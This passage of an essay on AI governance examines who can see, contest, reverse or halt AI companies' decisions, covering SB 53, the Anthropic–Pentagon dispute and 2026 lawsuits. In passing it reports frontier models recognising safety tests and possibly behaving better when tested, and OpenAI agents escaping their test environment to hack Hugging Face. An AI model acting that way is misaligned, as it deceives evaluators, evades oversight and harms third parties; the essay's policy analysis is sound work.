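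Accountability is narrower. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum does not have to impose them every time. A company that posts a 200-page risk report on its website is being transparent, but this alone does not make it accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the report.

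Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two models of who should hold power-holders to account. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who gave them their power, while under the participation model they answer to those their decisions affect. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, but many of its critics want it to answer to the poor people its projects affect.

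AI companies fit neither model well. Shareholders entrust power to managers, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. Accountability to everyone affected is too broad a standard. Anyone who buys petrol is affected by the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, but few people think this entitles every motorist to a vote there. A frontier model could affect almost anyone, so any practical arrangement needs a way to choose who represents the people affected.

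Taken together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any decision:

- Who can see it, along with the reasons for it?
- Who can contest it before someone who has to respond?
- Who can reverse it?
- Who can remove the decider?

Power should count as correctable only if someone other than the decision-maker can correct its use, and the decision-maker cannot withdraw that authority at will. Otherwise, a company could meet this standard by appointing a critic it can dismiss at any time.

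The ability to reverse a decision also has to be available in time. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which works after the fact, from checks and balances, which can prevent an action. In the US constitution, impeachment is a form of accountability and the president's veto is a check. Decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, need a check beforehand.

People can remove a decision-maker only if they know who made the decision. Bovens calls the difficulty of finding out "the problem of many hands", because a decision may pass through several committees before it takes effect. The problem also arises in AI. For example, it is uncertain who can halt a release at Google DeepMind.

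### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the questions to three simplified arrangements.

| | A company that may rewrite its own safety policy | A company whose outside evaluators can publish but not stop a release | A body whose mandate lapses unless those affected renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the decision? | The public sees the new text, and insiders see how the company arrived at it | The evaluators, and later their readers | Those affected, if they insist on information before renewing |
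| Who can contest it? | Anyone can complain, but the company need not answer | The evaluators, in public, but the company need not answer | Those affected, at the latest when renewal is due |
| Who can reverse it? | Only the company | Only the company | Nobody outside the body between renewals, unless there is a right of appeal |
| Who can remove the decider? | The board or the shareholders | The board or the shareholders | Those affected, by not renewing |

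#### The company that rewrites its own policy

Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months. It later changes this to every six months, and then to "when appropriate", following its own amendment procedure each time. The policy is easy to change, but only the company can change it, so someone who thinks the last change is dangerous can do no more than write to the company and hope it reconsiders.

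The problem is that nobody outside the company can insist on a change to the policy or block one. Making the policy unchangeable would not solve this, because the company needs to be able to correct its mistakes.

US regulation of medical devices combines flexibility with an outside check. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker of a device that uses AI agrees in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a range of changes it may make. It can then make those changes without a new review, but needs one for any change outside the range. The FDA can also recall the device. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) suggests the same approach for frontier AI, with agreed thresholds and test methods and a regulator that has to approve anything beyond them. A company could still correct a badly designed test quickly, but it couldn't abolish testing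 without the regulator's approval.

Shareholders may not be able to remove the person who decides either. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

#### The evaluators who can only publish

Outside evaluators clearly improve the answer to the first question. Their other effects depend on who reads their reports. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and public auditors can usually expose mismanagement but not order anyone to stop it. They are often effective anyway, because they report to a parliament or minister who can. If evaluators report that a new model is very good at breaking into computer systems, a regulator with the power to restrict the model may do so. Where no regulator has that power, the report may cause only brief bad publicity.

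The UK AI Security Institute comes close to this second arrangement. According to Rost, it can publish its findings but cannot demand access, require changes or block a release. Companies can stop cooperating at any time, and no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. A small change, such as a duty to report refusals, would at least prevent companies from withdrawing quietly.

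Even with full access, evaluators may not see what they need to. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. Rost also cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even honest evaluators will produce a report that is too favourable.

#### The mandate that lapses

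Removing somebody from power usually takes effort, and people who are busy or divided may never manage it. A mandate that expires shifts the effort to the holder, who has to win support to continue. An AI licensing body with a five-year mandate, for example, would need to persuade those affected that the first five years had gone well.

The protection a deadline gives depends on who can renew the power. Under US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. The president who decides whether to renew an emergency also holds the powers it brings, so the deadline has corrected very little.

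If a body's job is to restrain AI companies, letting its mandate lapse also removes a check on them, so they would have good reason to campaign against renewal. They could correctly argue that they are among those affected. A safer rule might let the body's members lose their seats but transfer its powers to a successor.

Five years is also a long time in AI. A body that made a disastrous decision in its first month could stay in office for almost five more years. A mandate that expires therefore works best alongside an appeal process that can reverse individual decisions.

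### How Rost rated the companies' commitments

Rost's April 2026 paper applies a broader test to six arrangements for governing AI. One is the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, including the White House and Seoul texts and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Rating | Main reason |
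|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those subject to the decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, without democratic authorisation |
| Accountability | Are there information, a forum and consequences? | Failing | Companies choose what to disclose, and no outside body can demand a justification or impose a consequence |
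| Corrigibility | Can someone outside correct or halt the system? | Strained | Companies have delayed or restricted some releases themselves, but no institution can make them do so |
| Non-domination | Can those affected contest the decisions? | Failing | Companies revise their commitments alone, and those affected cannot challenge a release |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained | Companies apply one policy everywhere, whatever local communities prefer |
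| Institutional resilience | Does the arrangement still work if one part fails? | Failing | If a company's internal safety governance breaks down, nothing outside replaces it |

This was the worst result of the six. The FDA's regulation of medical AI did best, with strong ratings for accountability and corrigibility. The EU's AI Act had three strained ratings and no failing ones.

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, assigned all 36 ratings alone, using a framework Rost had also developed. The paper sets out the criteria and evidence, and calls for independent raters to repeat the exercise. Until they do, the ratings are best treated as one informed person's structured opinion.

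Some of these judgments would probably hold if a second person reviewed them, because an arrangement fails on accountability if any of the three parts is missing. A reader who thinks that companies disclose a fair amount would still find it difficult to name a forum that can make them justify their conduct under these commitments.

The legitimacy rating is easier to dispute. It is "failing" only if the arrangement exercises "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic approval. Nobody votes on a carmaker's internal safety rules, and few people call them illegitimate, so the rating depends on frontier developers being more like governments than like carmakers. One argument that they are is that their decisions may affect people who never chose to use their products, but this is also true of carmakers, since cars can hit pedestrians. Developers differ partly in the scale of their possible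 effects, and partly because carmakers work under much more detailed public rules.

The corrigibility rating looks too generous. The criteria concern correction from outside, yet the commitments get credit because companies can correct themselves. The UK institute is rated "failing" because it cannot make companies change anything, even though both ratings concern largely the same companies and models. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate the commitments as failing on corrigibility too, and that subsidiarity may not apply to private arrangements. Both changes together would move the result from four failing ratings out of six to five out of five.

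The paper rates what the commitments achieve by themselves, separately from the laws that apply to the same companies. It states that no institution can compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to do so within the EU. The companies are therefore now somewhat more constrained than they would be by the commitments alone.

Rost also suggests that more disclosure would not fix the commitments, because the same company sets the standard, runs the test and judges the result. Giving a regulator the power to order a stop may be easier than creating real public understanding of the models. Officials can order a company to withdraw a model without knowing how it works internally, but they need a reliable way to tell when they should.

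### From a complaint to a changed decision

A right to complain is of little use if complaints can't change anything. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, proposes the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's ability to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. In AI safety research, "corrigibility" usually means that a system accepts correction or shutdown, but Tran uses it to describe the institutions around the system.

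Authoritative corrigibility has four requirements:

1. There is a route for recording relevant evidence.
2. The evidence reaches an authority responsible for the decision.
3. That authority gives a reasoned response, which others can review.
4. It has the practical power to carry out its response.

Suppose an outside tester finds that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens. If the tester can only email a general address, the first requirement is not met. If the report goes to an advisory panel that never speaks to whoever approves releases, the second is unmet. If the reply is just "we take safety seriously", the third is unmet, because the reply gives no reasons to review. If the safety team agrees with the tester but cannot delay the launch, the fourth is unmet.

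An institution that reviews the evidence from a challenge and keeps the system can still be corrigible, provided it documents its reasons and can revisit the decision. A change that follows a complaint does not prove that the process for challenging decisions works, because a company might have withdrawn a model for an unrelated reason, such as losing money. Tran would look for records that trace a particular concern to a decision by an identifiable person or body.

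In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the British lawmakers' complaint reached Google, and the company replied. But the process stopped at the third requirement, because no independent party had to judge whether the reply was adequate, and no one outside Google could order it to change its reporting practice.

Correction also requires a workable alternative. Tran describes a hospital where an oversight committee can suspend a system but can hardly use that authority, because the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without the system. In a second hospital, switching to another system would be easy, but nobody has to consider a complaint. As more businesses and public services come to depend on one AI model, more of them may end up like the first hospital. A regulator could then have the legal power to withdraw the model but be afraid to use it.

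These requirements are weaker than the four-question test in one respect, because the responsible authority may be a company's own management. A developer with an excellent internal complaints procedure could satisfy them even if outsiders had no power. Tran treats the authority's legitimacy as a separate question. An internal procedure can still prevent many mistakes, especially those that management would also want to avoid, but it is least likely to work when the mistake is profitable.

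Outsiders need resources of their own to use any of these routes. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, name three conditions for the public to contest companies' decisions on AI: people must be able to organise, powers must be separate, and sources of information must be independent. Consultations run by the companies rarely meet these conditions. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. In exercises like this, the company normally decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

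### Who should decide the pace of AI?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing how to arrange it. A few days later, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the decision should not be left to Amodei or the industry.

Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. This is close to Popper's point. Even if a company's leader is the best available, people need protection in case that judgement is wrong or the leader's incentives change.

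Much of the article concerns a proposal for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that the comparison leaves out the government, which requires banks to admit the supervisors and can impose heavy fines.

Pay could also undermine the evaluators' independence. Karpf reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills earned $80,000, the obvious next step would be to apply to Anthropic, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired may avoid offending the company. Matching the company's salaries would solve that problem, but Karpf expects the money to come from Anthropic's own funders.

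Karpf compares this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Enron case supports his worry about money better than his faith in government requirements, because a legal duty to have an auditor wasn't enough while the auditor depended so heavily on the client. US law already required companies like Enron to have independent audits, and Andersen still approved the accounts while earning consulting fees from Enron. Congress later created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit.

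#### "No public authority is ready"

Defenders of company-led restraint can reply that no public authority is yet competent to set the pace of AI development. Rost's cases give them some support. No statute established the UK institute, and ministers changed its remit twice in 15 months. In the EU, 14 of the 27 member states had named no national authority by the AI Act's deadline. The Commission supervises the most capable models itself, but its enforcement powers are still new. The US Congress is deadlocked.

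If Karpf is right that outside evaluators would leave for higher pay at Anthropic, many civil servants would too, which would make a public authority harder to build. He mentions a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That could happen without a new agency. But the commission mainly acts against deceptive or unfair business practices, so it is better placed to punish a company for misleading customers than to decide how quickly the whole industry should move.

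The reply is a good reason to welcome restraint by companies in the meantime, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. A company could already give an outside body an irrevocable contractual right to delay a release for a fixed period. Companies also have some influence over whether a competent authority exists, since they lobby on the laws that would create one and hire many of the people who could staff it.

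#### "States can go uncorrected too"

The second reply is that giving the decision to a government may only move the problem. Federal supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. A state can also use its power too freely. Grant and Keohane argue that a very powerful state may be largely immune to outside sanctions, as the United States was when it went to war in Iraq in 2003.

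The US government's voluntary review of frontier models does poorly on the first two questions of the test, because officials have kept its terms from the public and companies have no enforceable rights under it. The government does better than a company on the other two questions, because Congress can change the law, a later president can revoke the executive order behind the review, and voters can remove members of Congress and the president. This comparison favours public authority, but mainly where it has published rules and a right of appeal.

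Elections protect only those who can vote in them. Someone in Kenya cannot remove an American chief executive or regulator. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states tend to favour their own citizens over foreigners. Kenya's government could restrict a model at home, but that would not protect Kenyans from a cyberattack carried out with the same model from another country.

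## Non-sovereign instruments and the state

None of the main AI commitments is backed by a state's power to command or punish, but all of them apply in countries whose governments have that power. When a company decides what to promise and whether to keep its promises, it has to consider what the government would otherwise do. A government may also try to make a company break a promise that the government dislikes, or it may pass a law that requires the company to keep its promises.

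### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies often adopt and follow their own rules because they expect the state to impose worse ones if they don't. These private rules work in what the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's ability to impose a decision.

In 2000, for example, European makers of PVC plastic promised to recycle more of it and phase out some toxic additives while the European Commission was considering legislation on PVC. That year, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions had fallen faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, where companies presumably had more reason to expect new rules. Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, since environmental groups can also embarrass a company directly.

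Suppose a company expects a law to cost it 100 and a voluntary promise to cost it 10. It puts the chance of the law at 50 percent without the promise and 20 percent with it. Its expected cost is then 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 if it keeps the promise and 0.5 × 100 = 50 if it promises nothing. If a new government cuts those chances to 10 and 4 percent, the expected cost becomes 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 14 with the promise and 0.1 × 100 = 10 without it, so the company is better off dropping the promise.

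The threat of a law also has to depend on what companies do. If a company expects the same law whatever it promises, its promises can't help it avoid that law. And because a law would apply to every company, each may hope that its rivals' promises will be enough to prevent it.

#### What happened when the threat faded

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was part of the threat of state action behind the early AI promises. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

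If companies had kept their promises only because of the threat of regulation, they should have started dropping them. Some later events fit this prediction. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons two weeks later. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, although the company said it still stood by them. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one of its reasons was that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

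Other evidence suggests the opposite. Within three weeks of the revocation, five companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept giving the federal testing body access to their models, even after the administration renamed it to drop the word "safety".

The effect of the revocation is hard to isolate. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made many American developers more worried about competition, and this alone could explain some of the retreat. Regulation also remained a threat, since the EU's AI Act was already law and California was still working on a bill. At most, the episode suggests that promises with a date and a visible result can last for a while after a federal threat ends, and that companies found it easier to abandon expensive promises once the threat had weakened.

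The threat has since grown again. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won back control of Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate AI. Trump could still veto a bill, but companies now have more reason to consider how Congress would respond if they broke the Joint Commitment.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A state can also use its power against limits that a company sets on the use of its products. In 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

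In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's lawyers said the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Trump also ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company. The German broadcaster DW reported that the designation requires defence contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their work for the government. The government was therefore restricting what other companies could buy, as well as withdrawing its own business.

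The department made two designations under different statutes, so there are two court cases. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it received one determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March.

| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
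| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked it for the time being | April: the court refused to pause it |
| Main ruling | August: the judge found it unlawful | 25 September: the court upheld it, 2 to 1 |
| What the losing side planned | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic was considering further review |

The San Francisco judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In the judge's view, the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its position on how to use AI.

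The judges in Washington viewed the second designation differently and refused to pause it in April. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (MeriTalk). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

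The results may differ partly because of the statutes' wording. The first statute is about sabotage by an "adversary", which hardly describes an American company in a contract dispute, while the second covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic's victory in San Francisco has limited practical effect because the September decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems. After a ruling in Anthropic's favour, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

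Anthropic's limit constrained the company itself, which lost military business and went to court rather than drop it. It is much less clear that the limit constrained the Pentagon, because a supplier's refusal can stop a state only if the state has no good alternative. Even the March ruling that favoured Anthropic left the department free to choose other suppliers, as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* pointed out, and several of Anthropic's rivals are seeking defence work.

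Judge Katsas's reasoning could affect other companies that want to set such limits. The majority was worried about Anthropic's continuing control over its product, the same control that lets a developer enforce any limit on use. A company that promises the public it will prevent certain uses may therefore look like an unreliable supplier to a government that wants those uses. Anthropic's lawyers argued at a hearing in May that the government could decline to buy the model if the model didn't meet its needs. That seems a fair answer for a new purchase, but it is less convincing for a model that the military already uses in its systems.

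### How SB 53 gives a promise legal force

California, by contrast, has given legal force to promises that companies write themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management but gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

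The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which in California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers have these main duties:

| Duty | What the company has to do | Who gets the information |
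|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days | The public |
| Report on each new model | Summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework and any role for outside evaluators | The public |
| Internal use | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
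| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Honest statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework | Anyone |
| Whistleblowers | Allow staff to report serious dangers without retaliation | Regulators and managers |

A company that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

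Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and exempted misleading statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

#### The first test of the reporting rule

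The narrower definition of an incident had a practical effect within seven months. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

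This could happen because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

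In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before it passed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that an accident can change what a company wants from the state, though OpenAI may have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to influence them.

#### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The duty to follow one's own framework has led to a more direct dispute. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that the law requires. OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers in each. In September, the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of it and GPT-6 Astra without publishing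 any tiers. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer is weakest on loss of control because, according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that would not be a complete defence, because its reports on new models must include the assessments it makes under its legal framework.

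If the allegation is correct, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three violations. The Midas Project cannot take the company to court under SB 53, and the attorney general has not publicly brought a case over the missing tiers. So far in this dispute, the law has mainly given critics a specific text to hold OpenAI to. The Seoul commitments gave them less, because Google could argue about what its own promises meant and nobody had the authority to decide.

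A company can also make an enforceable promise in exchange for something it needs from the state. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to decide whether to object to OpenAI's restructuring plan. He cleared it after signing a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

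### When a broken promise becomes deception

Older laws that punish companies for misleading people can also apply to safety promises, even where no statute mentions AI. A court applying these laws has to consider what the company told people as well as what it did.

#### Consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. A company that promises to test every model while planning to skip some tests misleads people when it makes the promise, not only when it later claims to be keeping it.

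The commission has used this rule against broken privacy promises for decades. It accused Facebook of breaking voluntary promises by telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it, and in 2012 it ordered the company to stop misrepresenting its practices. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

AI safety promises are harder to fit into this framework because they mostly protect people other than the customer. If a promise didn't affect any customer's choice, it may not be material, however much it mattered to the public.

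California's Unfair Competition Law is broader and forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The attorney general can ask for up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum for one defendant would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, counting individual pieces of marketing as violations.

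#### Investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue if it misled them about something a reasonable investor would consider important. For most statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. But the company is generally liable for material errors in the registration statement it files before selling its shares, even if nobody intended to deceive.

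Safety claims can fall under these rules. The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed strict dam safety practices. In January 2019 one of its dams collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale for misleading investors about the dams, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million.

Investor lawsuits protect the public only indirectly. If an AI model harmed thousands of people but the developer's share price barely moved, investors would have little to claim. Courts also tend to dismiss cases about vague statements such as "safety is our priority", because no reasonable investor relies on them. A developer takes on much more legal risk by promising to run a particular test before every release.

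### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

Three lawsuits filed in San Francisco Superior Court rely on different combinations of these ideas. Reports up to mid-November mention no ruling in any of them.

| Filed | Who sued | Defendants | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group | OpenAI | The Hugging Face hack broke California's computer crime law |
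| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other non-profits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies | Developing the most advanced AI is an unfair or unlawful business practice |
| 16 November | The State of California | OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance |

#### The suit over the hack

LASST's case concerns the hack and does not depend on any broken promise. Duball's report of a class action over the hack may refer to the same case. The computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses another's computer system or causes someone else to do so. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

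OpenAI might argue that its agents acted on their own, but LASST relies on another California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This law doesn't establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which may become the main dispute. The company learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

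#### California's case against OpenAI

The state's case is the closest to a lawsuit over a broken promise. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He alleges that the company in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and, over several weeks, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

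The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, not SB 53. That choice makes some sense because the state had already said that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A public nuisance is an activity that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, so the state can argue the nuisance claim without finding a deceived customer or showing that safety promises are material to people who buy chatbots.

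Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money to those who lost it, and pay penalties (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI answered that it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, and has strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the state had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Suing only OpenAI might be unfair, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own safeguards inaccurately, as alleged.

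#### The suit to stop frontier development

The non-profits accept most of what the companies have said about danger and use it against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things will go "really, really badly", and similar warnings by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It also cites Anthropic's November 2026 registration statement, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs write that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong".

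The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing AI that matches or surpasses people (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. A day after the filing, no defendant had formally responded.

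The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the risks, which would matter in many kinds of case. They are weaker evidence that developing AI breaks a law, since people can legally do many things they know to be dangerous. A judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general business law when legislators have considered the same question and chosen a milder rule. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to fight the disputed practice, which should help these plaintiffs.

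### Does legal exposure make companies promise less?

If a company can be sued over a precise promise but not over a vague one, its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague. There is good evidence of this effect outside AI. In June 2024 Canada passed a law that required companies to back up their environmental claims with proper evidence or risk large fines. The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, responded by removing nearly all the content from its website, including its plans for reducing emissions. Some of those claims may have been misleading, in which case the public lost little.

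AI companies have so far responded mainly by keeping a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic writes in its voluntary policy that it will deal with legal requirements that differ from the policy "through separate documents", and it has published a framework for complying with SB 53|Anthropic.

OpenAI likewise has both the framework that SB 53 requires and its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is probably outside SB 53's duty to follow the required framework, although a false statement about keeping that promise could still be illegal.

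This separation lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk. But the legal documents go further in some places. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both cover loss of control, which OpenAI's voluntary policy does not assess, and Anthropic's also covers sabotage by AI. In these cases the law seems to have led the companies to write down more, though OpenAI may not have followed its document.

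In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. There is no good evidence yet that fear of lawsuits caused the change, although the timing is suggestive. Anthropic gave other reasons, chiefly competition and the difficulty of testing, and a fine of up to $1 million is too small to explain the change by itself.

The lawsuits of 2026 may have a stronger effect, because they create several legal risks for AI companies. Anthropic disclosed the danger of a catastrophe in its registration statement, and the non-profits now quote that disclosure in their complaint. If Anthropic had left it out, investors could later have accused the company of hiding a risk. Companies that promise restraint together may also be accused of illegal coordination. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business were sued for allegedly making an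 illegal agreement to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say less about danger and to avoid promises that depend on what its rivals do.

Researchers could test for this by comparing the wording of each company's frameworks before and after January 2026, and counting how often "we will" became "we may" or "we aim to". They could also compare developers above and below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, since those below it do not have to publish a framework. If only the larger companies' wording became vaguer, the law would be a likely cause.

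Losing some promises might be useful, since a promise that a company would drop as soon as a court could enforce it may never have been worth much. It would be worse to lose promises that a company intends to keep but can't guarantee, such as finishing every test on time. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company that makes an honest mistake in describing its work, but not one that misses a deadline in its own framework.

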